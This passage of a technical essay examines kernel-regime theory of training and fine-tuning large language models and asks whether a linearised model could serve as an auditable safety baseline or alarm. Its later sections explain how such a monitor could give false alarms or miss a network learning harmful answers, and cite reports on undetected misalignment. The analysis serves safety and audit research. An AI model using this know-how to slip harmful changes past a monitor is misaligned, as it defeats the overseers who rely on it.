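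Haas and colleagues concluded that the loss function explains this. Suppose a large step pushes an output to 100 when the target is 1. Under squared loss, the slope of the loss with respect to that output is 99, so the next step is far larger and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the slope is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the logits can grow without making the next step larger.

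This creates a range of learning rates in which the logits diverge as width grows, but the activations and gradients do not. Haas and colleagues call this "controlled divergence". The table applies their scaling results to SGD at width 10,000, leaving out constants.

| Learning rate | Size of the logits | Change in hidden layers after the first | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
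| 1/n = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | Stable, kernel regime | Stable, kernel regime |
| 1/n^(3/4) = 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | Controlled divergence | Unstable |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Controlled divergence | Unstable |
| 1/n^(1/4) = 0.1 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unstable | Unstable |

Under the standard parameterization with a learning rate of 1/√n, where n is the width, the first hidden layer changes by only about 1/n, or 0.0001 at a width of 10,000. The later hidden layers learn features, but the logits and the NTK grow without bound as the width increases. The infinite-width limit at this learning rate is therefore neither the kernel regime nor µP.

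This doesn't contradict the dichotomy theorem, which covers only stable scaling rules. Large networks seem to train in the range where the output diverges, which theorists had set aside.

The experiments support the account fairly well. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to a width of 16,384, and GPT-style language models up to a width of 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. With SGD, the largest workable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n under cross-entropy for both kinds of model, and as 1/n under squared loss for fully connected networks. The layers' changes already followed the predicted exponents at widths of 512 or less.

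The theory also implies that cross-entropy should beat squared loss by a wide margin only under the standard parameterization, since µP is stable with either loss. Eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed this pattern.

The proofs cover fully connected networks trained with SGD for a fixed number of steps. For transformers trained with Adam, the argument is mostly empirical, and other parts of the model, such as normalisation layers, also matter. These layers rescale the activations and usually include a trainable multiplier for each neuron. When Haas and colleagues removed these multipliers, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

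### How practice differs from the feature-learning limit

The choice of optimiser can change the regime. According to Haas and colleagues, Adam with the standard parameterization and a learning rate of 1/n changes the hidden layers by an amount independent of the width n, whereas SGD at the same rate leads to the kernel regime. Under Adam, the first layer still barely learns and the logits still grow.

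Finite width matters most when the dataset is large. Meta trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with a width of 4,096, on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual infinite-width theories instead assume a fixed dataset and unlimited width. Even on a far smaller dataset, Vyas and colleagues' four-layer transformer needed about LLaMA-3-8B's width to match the widest networks, and a longer run would probably need more width.

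Depth adds the unsettled choice between scaling rules for residual networks such as LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 blocks.

Mixtures of experts fit the theory less well. These models replace some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A developer can enlarge such a model by adding experts without widening any layer, and a limit in width alone does not describe this kind of growth. The output also changes abruptly when a small change in the weights makes the router send a token to a different expert, and no first-order expansion can capture that jump. It is unclear how much these jumps affect a whole training run.

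Published recipes suggest that many developers do not aim for the µP limit. Haas and colleagues describe the standard parameterization, with a single learning rate that developers retune at each model size, as the dominant practice for large models. They cite the 2024 report on OLMo, a family of fully open language models.

Haas and colleagues suggest that diverging logits in large models could explain several other details of published training recipes. The developers of OLMo and Google's PaLM add a "z-loss", a penalty on large logits. OLMo's developers also exempt the embedding layer, the first layer of a language model, from weight decay, which could help compensate for how little it learns. OLMo, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma all use normalisation layers with trainable multipliers. Developers may have adopted these techniques simply because they worked.

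*Tensor Programs V* showed that µP works for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, but this does not establish which rule any developer uses today. Some researchers recommend keeping the standard initial weights but using µP's learning rate for each layer. Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate under this combination changed with width on image datasets, because the logits still diverge. They recommend µP's learning rates over a single global rate, even though the standard parameterization works better than theory had suggested.

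The difference could matter to an auditor who relies on a model's output probabilities. Haas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that growing logits may partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident, and that wide µP networks may be better calibrated.

### Is fine-tuning close to linear?

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually takes far fewer steps, so the weights have less time to move. In 2023, Malladi and co-authors extended NTK theory to fine-tuning and found that it could show kernel behaviour under certain conditions, for example when a prompt presents the task in a form that suits the pretrained model. Sun and Raskutti (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* that this earlier analysis assumed pretraining had left the model nearly solving the new task, in the sense that the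 gradient on that task vanishes as the width grows.

Sun and Raskutti drop that assumption and prove that the kernel stays nearly constant when a wide transformer is fine-tuned for regression. But one step of their proof requires the pretrained weights to be within about 1/√n of their random starting values. The proof therefore covers only models that were already in the kernel regime during pretraining, and real pretraining probably breaks this condition.

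Their experiment still has some practical interest. They computed the empirical NTK of GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model, on 100 examples from each of six tasks, and measured how quickly its eigenvalues fell. Faster decay should mean a task needs fewer examples. Ranking the tasks by decay rate gave the correct order for three regression tasks and, separately, for three classification tasks. Random guessing would rank both groups correctly one time in 36, but some decay rates differed by less than their margins of error. Eigenvalues alone also don't measure how well the labels align with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues.

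#### Measurements of the kernel

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the kernels of four language models changed during fine-tuning. The kernels changed in size but mostly kept their direction. The table gives the cosine between the kernel before fine-tuning and after ten epochs, on 100 examples of financial sentiment analysis. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, IA3 trains multipliers on the activations, and full fine-tuning trains every weight.

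| Model | LoRA | IA3 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The direction also held on medical, legal and psychological tasks, and over 50 epochs on the financial task. But one Llama run fell to 0.959 after its first epoch and returned to 0.999 after the second. On medical questions, the average for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.979 by the tenth epoch, with wide variation between runs. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.02, ten times the highest rate that worked.

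Wang and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays near 1, training follows the path of a fixed kernel at a varying speed, plus an error. The error bound is looser than one might expect from a cosine near 1, because even at 0.99, the part of the new kernel that points in a new direction can be 14% as large as the whole kernel.

A kernel's weaker modes can also change completely while the cosine stays high. Suppose a kernel has two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 10 and 1, and training replaces the weaker one with a direction orthogonal to both. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 100/101, or about 0.99, but an auditor could not use the original kernel to assess an ability that depends on the new weaker mode.

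This possibility is realistic because a few directions seem to dominate the kernels of language models. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, divided the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues by the largest one, which roughly counts the directions that matter. For kernels computed at single token positions in three models, including LLaMA-3-8B, this ratio ranged from 1.5 to 5.2.

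Wang and colleagues also used the initial kernel to select training data. For each task, they started with 1,000 examples and added the 9,000 from a general collection that had the highest NTK similarity to the task. Llama's average score over eight tests was 76.6, compared with 68.7 after training on the 1,000 examples alone.

Most of this gain may not depend on the kernel. The full method first narrows the collection by comparing the model's hidden activations, then applies the kernel. On four of the tests, this simpler first step alone came within an average of 2.3 points of the full method, and most of the difference came from a single test on contracts.

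#### LLaMA-3-8B

Kowsher and Chen looked at both weights and activations in LLaMA-3-8B. When they fine-tuned it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, no group of weights moved by more than about 1.1% of its size on average. They take this as support for the kernel regime, but the weights would move by a similar amount whether or not the network learned features. µP predicts that weights between hidden layers move by only about 1/√n of their size, where n is the network's width, or 1.6% at this model's width of 4,096.

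Their kernel measurements are more direct, though these compare hidden activations instead of parameter gradients. They trained through only the last 100 tokens of each text and computed the cosine between the kernels before and after fine-tuning, at several layers and positions. The cosine was between about 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ, and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. At 0.92, the component of the new kernel orthogonal to the old one has 39% of the new kernel's norm, so the linear approximation is doubtful for ARC-Challenge.

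On ARC-Challenge, almost all of the kernel's change happened in the first epoch, and the kernel stayed nearly still for the next three. Fort and colleagues saw something similar in a small image classifier, where a linearised model did much better if they first trained the network normally for a few epochs. A linear approximation of fine-tuning might therefore work better if it is expanded around a checkpoint taken shortly after fine-tuning begins.

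Kowsher and Chen say their measurements "do not establish exact laziness" and treat the kernel as a design tool. Behaviour can also change substantially while the kernel stays nearly fixed. Fine-tuning through the last 100 tokens raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 44% to 76%. Full fine-tuning on the same task reached 73% but lowered average accuracy on four other tests by 6.6 points. A linearised model's outputs can change just as much, so an auditor still has to test abilities outside the fine-tuning task.

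### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

Many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because the model trains on its own attempts, the closed-form solution would not apply even to a linearised model.

Two papers nevertheless found that these runs follow simple paths. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both the weights and the outputs change almost in proportion to the number of steps for most of training. Straight-line fits explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7). *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that most of the change in the weights lies along a single direction.

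A straight path through weight space does not imply that the model is in the kernel regime, because the output can still change in a highly nonlinear way along it. If the two-weight network a·w·x starts from a = w = 0.01, both weights stay equal throughout training, so every checkpoint lies on one straight line. But the network's NTK, a² + w², grows from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000.

An R² of 0.7 is also a lenient standard. A straight line fits the same network's output, measured at times 0 to 6, with an R² of 0.78, even though that output includes a plateau and a steep rise. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* rejects the ideas that small learning rates keep the model within a locally linear region and that AdamW merely smooths the fluctuations.

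Successful extrapolation is stronger evidence of regularity. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* finds the main direction of change in the early checkpoints, fits a straight line to progress along it, and extends the line to predict the weights of later checkpoints. Using more directions or a curved fit gave no further improvement. The other paper also extrapolated from early steps, and the resulting models matched or outperformed the trained ones with less training.

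An advantage of this kind of forecast over extending a loss curve is that it gives the developer a complete model to test. An evaluator could look for dangerous abilities in the extrapolated model before the real run reaches that point. But the two papers evaluate their predictions mainly by performance on the tasks rewarded in training. The extrapolated model could match the trained one on mathematics problems and still differ in some rare behaviour, so the evaluator would need to repeat the tests on the trained model.

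## Could a linearised model serve as a safety baseline?

A safety baseline is a model whose behaviour people can calculate and check well enough to rely on it, or to compare it with a model they understand less. A developer could train a whole model in the kernel regime, linearise only the fine-tuning of a pretrained model, or run a linearised copy beside an ordinary model and investigate when their outputs differ.

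Researchers have built working linear fine-tuning methods, but mainly to delete data, protect privacy and combine models. The closest anyone seems to have come to proposing a safety baseline trained wholly in the kernel regime is Roberts's half-joking forum remark about µP. Some work measures the gap between a network and its linearised copy, which could be read as treating the copy as a baseline, but it uses the gap to test a theory, not as a warning sign.

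### What each design would have to guarantee

To serve as a safety baseline, a model would have to stay in the kernel regime throughout training and still be good enough to use. On some photograph tasks it would lose little accuracy, but it could not learn the bank's three-answer rule from a realistic number of records. It could also remain fragile to small changes in its inputs, even if it were certified against tampering with its training data.

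Linear fine-tuning replaces the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights, θ₀, and trains only the change from θ₀. Its guarantees cover the fine-tuning data and require θ₀ to be independent of that data. The linearised model's output is exactly linear in the change. If the developer instead deploys the ordinary network with its weights kept close to θ₀, an auditor also needs a limit on how far its output can differ from the linearised model's.

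A linearised copy would work as an alarm only if dangerous changes made it disagree with the original model and harmless changes did not.

### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Ordinary fine-tuning often changes the kernel's direction only slightly, but nothing forces it to. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that keeps the weights near θ₀. Training then minimises

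(sum of squared errors) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The bound depends on three constants. E is the square root of the pretrained model's summed squared errors on the fine-tuning data. L is the most that the outputs on that data can change per unit of movement in the weights, and M is the corresponding limit for the outputs' gradients. A small M means the network is nearly linear around θ₀.

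The errors push the weights away from θ₀ at a speed of at most 2LE, while the penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance. After training for time t, the distance is therefore at most

2LE·(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

which never exceeds 2LE/λ. Without the penalty, the corresponding limit is 2LEt, which keeps growing.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then prove that the outputs of the network and the linearised model on the fine-tuning data differ by at most

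2L²E·(4ME/λ + 1)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The term 4ME/λ comes from changes in the kernel, and a stronger penalty shrinks it. The constant 1 remains no matter how large λ is, because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model that trains without the penalty. An extreme penalty would freeze the network while the linearised model kept learning.

The bound eventually grows in proportion to training time, so it becomes uninformative. If L, M and E all equal 1 and λ is 2, the bound is 0.06 at time 0.1 and 3.4 at time 1. Neither model's training error can rise above its starting size of 1, so the gap between them can never exceed 2. At time 1, the linearised model still has at least 14% of its initial error in every mode, so the bound becomes uninformative before training is complete.

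A version with the same penalty on both models would be more useful for an audit. Repeating the proof that way limits the gap to 10L²ME²/λ², however long training lasts. With λ = 10, the gap in the example stays below 0.1, but the weights can move by at most 0.2, which changes the outputs by at most 0.2 and leaves at least 80% of the error. The penalty works best on a network that was already close to linear. If M were 0.01 instead of 1, λ = 2 would limit the gap to 0.025 without ruling out a complete fit.

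L and M also have to hold at every point the weights reach. If they hold only within a distance r of θ₀, λ must be at least 2LE/r to keep the weights in that region permanently. With r = 1, the threshold in the example is 2. With λ = 1, the guarantee would hold only until time 0.69.

### The penalty in practice

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. The tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The table shows how far the weights moved, the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearised model, and the network's accuracy.

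| λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Moderate penalties reduced accuracy only slightly, but they also did little to make the network linear. On SST-2, λ = 0.5 cut the distance by 72%, but the gap grew. At λ = 50, the distance was almost nine times smaller than without a penalty, but the gap had fallen by only 39%. Accuracy at this setting was 5.1 points lower on CoLA and 2.3 points lower on SST-2.

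The remaining gap could matter to an auditor. At λ = 50, the divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities on SST-2 was 0.32. If this is an average per review in natural logarithms, it is about the same as the divergence when one model gives an answer a probability of 90% and the other gives it 53%.

These experiments do not test the bound itself. The theory assumes squared loss and gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. They also switched off the penalty wherever it would have raised the training error, whereas the bound on the gap assumes a constant penalty.

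Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated a smoothness constant for how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and it rose by less than 2% as they moved the weights away from θ₀ in random directions. But the bound requires how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. Without estimates of L and M, nobody can calculate a guarantee for this model.

The linear approximation was more useful for forecasting which tasks would be hard. Before fine-tuning, the researchers computed the NTK on 32 training examples and divided its largest eigenvalue by its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. When they fine-tuned the attention keys in three layers, ranking four tasks by this ratio gave the same order as ranking them by final accuracy. For the largest dataset, the calculation took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. The ranking was less reliable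 for another model, OPT-125M, where the task with the lowest ratio had an accuracy of 70% and another reached 82%. Even a reliable ranking of tasks would not predict how a model will respond to a particular input.

### Deleting data from a linearised model

Deploying the linearised model itself avoids the gap. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues did this in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) so that a developer could honour requests to delete training data. They trained a set of core weights in the usual way, on data that nobody would ask to delete. They then froze these and trained a second set, the user weights, which enter the model only linearly.

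With squared loss and a penalty on large user weights, the training loss is quadratic in the user weights and has a single minimum, so one step can move them from the minimum for all the data to the minimum for the remaining data. For example, suppose there is one user weight, which adds the same amount to every score, and three records need additions of 1, 1 and 4. Ignoring the penalty, the best weight is their average, 2. After the third record is removed, the slope of the loss on the other two is 1 + 1 = 2 and its curvature is 2. Subtracting the slope divided by the curvature from the old weight gives 2 − 2/2 = 1, the same weight as retraining on those two records.

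In a large network, the matrix of curvatures is too big to store, so Golatkar and colleagues approximate the step with further training. They then add random noise to hide traces the approximation leaves. They also prove an upper limit on how much information about the deleted data the weights can retain. More noise lowers this limit but eventually reduces accuracy.

They tested the method on a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to several image tasks. They deleted 10% of the training data in ten rounds, and each round took two or three passes through the data, compared with 50 for retraining. The resulting model was similar to a retrained one in its errors, in how quickly it relearned the deleted images, and in how well an attacker could tell which images had been in the training set.

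The linearised network was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning, but only after its ReLUs were replaced with a variant that lets some of the negative signal through. Without this change, it was only slightly more accurate than a new output layer trained on the pretrained features.

Later work extends the design to cases where the developer no longer has the original training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses substitute data and added noise, and reports competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) also relies on a linearised network for its neural network experiments.

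### Accuracy and composition in transformers

Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, applied linear fine-tuning to a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They compute the linearised output in one modified pass through the network, which can take up to twice as much computation as an ordinary pass. The table compares the accuracy of three methods: linear fine-tuning of the last seven attention blocks, ordinary fine-tuning of the same blocks, and training only a new output layer. The tasks are ordered from most to least similar to ImageNet.

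| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linear fine-tuning | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 93.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 86.7% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Stanford Dogs | 84.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 87.3% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| FGVC-Aircrafts | 77.7% | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 75.6% | 71.3% | 57.4% |
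| Average | 85.5% | 84.5% | 81.6% |

The average difference between linear and ordinary fine-tuning was one point, but linear fine-tuning was 17 points behind on the aircraft task, where the pretrained features were least suitable. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the first five tasks, but so did training the output layer alone, so these tasks apparently needed few new features. A developer would have to measure the difference separately for each new task.

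Linear fine-tuning also lets a developer train separate models on different pieces of the data and combine them. Averaging the weight changes of several linearised models produces a model whose output is exactly the average of their outputs. If each of 50 models is trained on a different piece, subtracting one model's contribution completely removes the influence of its piece, with no further training.

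Splitting the data reduces a linearised model's accuracy, though much less than an ordinary network's. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one attention block separately on each piece and averaged the weights. With 50 pieces, this gave an average accuracy over the seven tasks of 75.7% for linearised models and 62.2% for ordinary networks. Ordinary fine-tuning of that block on all the data reached 85.0%, which is 9.3 points higher than the combined linearised model, but the combined model allows any piece to be deleted immediately. Removing half of the 50 pieces lowered its accuracy by another 4.0 points.

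*Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) also uses linear fine-tuning, to reduce interference between tasks that a model learns one after another. Its merging rule gives each parameter its own weighting, so the merged output is no longer a simple average of the separate outputs. This may improve accuracy, but it removes the property that would let an auditor separate the contributions.

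Linearity also helped with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise to training. Under the strictest privacy setting Liu and colleagues tested, linear fine-tuning of a whole attention block classified 46.3% of birds correctly, compared with 11.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. But training only the output layer reached 44.9%. A developer who needs privacy could therefore get most of the benefit by training only that layer, which is simpler and also keeps the model linear in its trainable weights.

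### A linearised copy as an alarm

A developer could monitor an ordinary network by putting its weight change, θ − θ₀, into the linearised model and comparing the two models' outputs. This needs only the modified pass that Liu and colleagues describe, not a kernel matrix, but a disagreement between the outputs would be hard to interpret.

Linearising the two-weight network a·w·x around a = 1 and w = 1 gives an output of a + w − 1 at x = 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights to a = 2 and w = 0.5, the network's output is still 1 but the linearised output is 1.5, so the alarm sounds although the network's output has not changed. If fine-tuning instead leaves a at 1 and raises w to 3, both outputs are 3, so the network's output triples without setting off the alarm.

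The RoBERTa results suggest that false alarms would be common. Even without a penalty, fine-tuning on film reviews produced a divergence of 0.54 between the network and a linearised model, although the change was not dangerous. The baseline could also miss dangerous behaviour. A linearised model can learn whatever its gradient features allow, so a network could learn to give harmful answers while agreeing closely with its linearised copy.

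A kernel method fitted to the training data could serve as another kind of copy of the trained network. Mahowald and colleagues note that such a method approximates the network well only under certain conditions, including near-lazy training and labels that align with the kernel's strongest modes. They cite earlier uses of these kernels to detect data shifts, estimate uncertainty and study robustness, all in small models.

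Comparing a linearised copy with the real network could still help check whether an audit of the copy applies to the network. If the two disagree about an applicant, the bank should not use the copy to explain the decision. Even if they agree, the explanation could be wrong, because the real network might respond differently to the removal of a training record. To check this, the auditor would need to retrain the real network without some of the records.

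### The pretrained model remains unexamined

The main objection to linear fine-tuning as a safety baseline is that it makes only the changes from fine-tuning easy to audit. Pretraining determines both the starting output, f(x; θ₀), and the gradient that multiplies the change in weights. If the pretrained model already uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, an exact account of the bank's fine-tuning records will not explain why it does so. Golatkar and colleagues assume that the core data never needs deletion, and Liu and colleagues' privacy guarantee holds only if the model was pretrained on "safe data". These assumptions are reasonable for a public image collection, but an auditor of a language model may be most worried about what the model learned in pretraining.

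One reply is that the change made by fine-tuning may be what the auditor needs to check. Suppose a regulator has already tested a pretrained model, and a bank updates it every month. The regulator could ask which records caused a new rejection, or whether the rejection would disappear without one supplier's data. Linear fine-tuning makes these questions much easier to answer. Anyone who kept the pretrained weights can undo the whole update after either linear or ordinary fine-tuning, so that is not an advantage of the linear method.

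The reply is convincing for questions about the fine-tuning data, but not for the safety of the combined model. A small change can expose an ability that the pretrained model already had. Suppose a pretrained model chooses between refusing a dangerous request and answering it, and the logit for answering is 2 lower than the logit for refusing, so the probability of answering is 12%. If fine-tuning raises the logit for answering by 3, the probability becomes 73%. An auditor could trace the increase to particular fine-tuning records, but would learn nothing about where the dangerous knowledge came from. They would also have to think of the request in order to test it, because the change is still a nonlinear function of the input.

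Repeated updates create another difficulty. If the bank expands the model around the original θ₀ every month, the changes add up and each month's contribution stays separate, but the features never improve. If it instead expands around the latest weights, the new gradients depend on earlier months' data, so deleting an old record would also alter the later features, and the exact calculation would no longer cover the record's full effect.

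Even a partial guarantee would be stronger than much of the evidence auditors now have about frontier models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced unknown, pervasive misalignment in the models it covers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument about misalignment for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

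Linear fine-tuning could replace some of this judgement with calculation, but only for the last stage of training. It would not help an auditor rule out misalignment that arose earlier, in pretraining or a long run of reinforcement learning.
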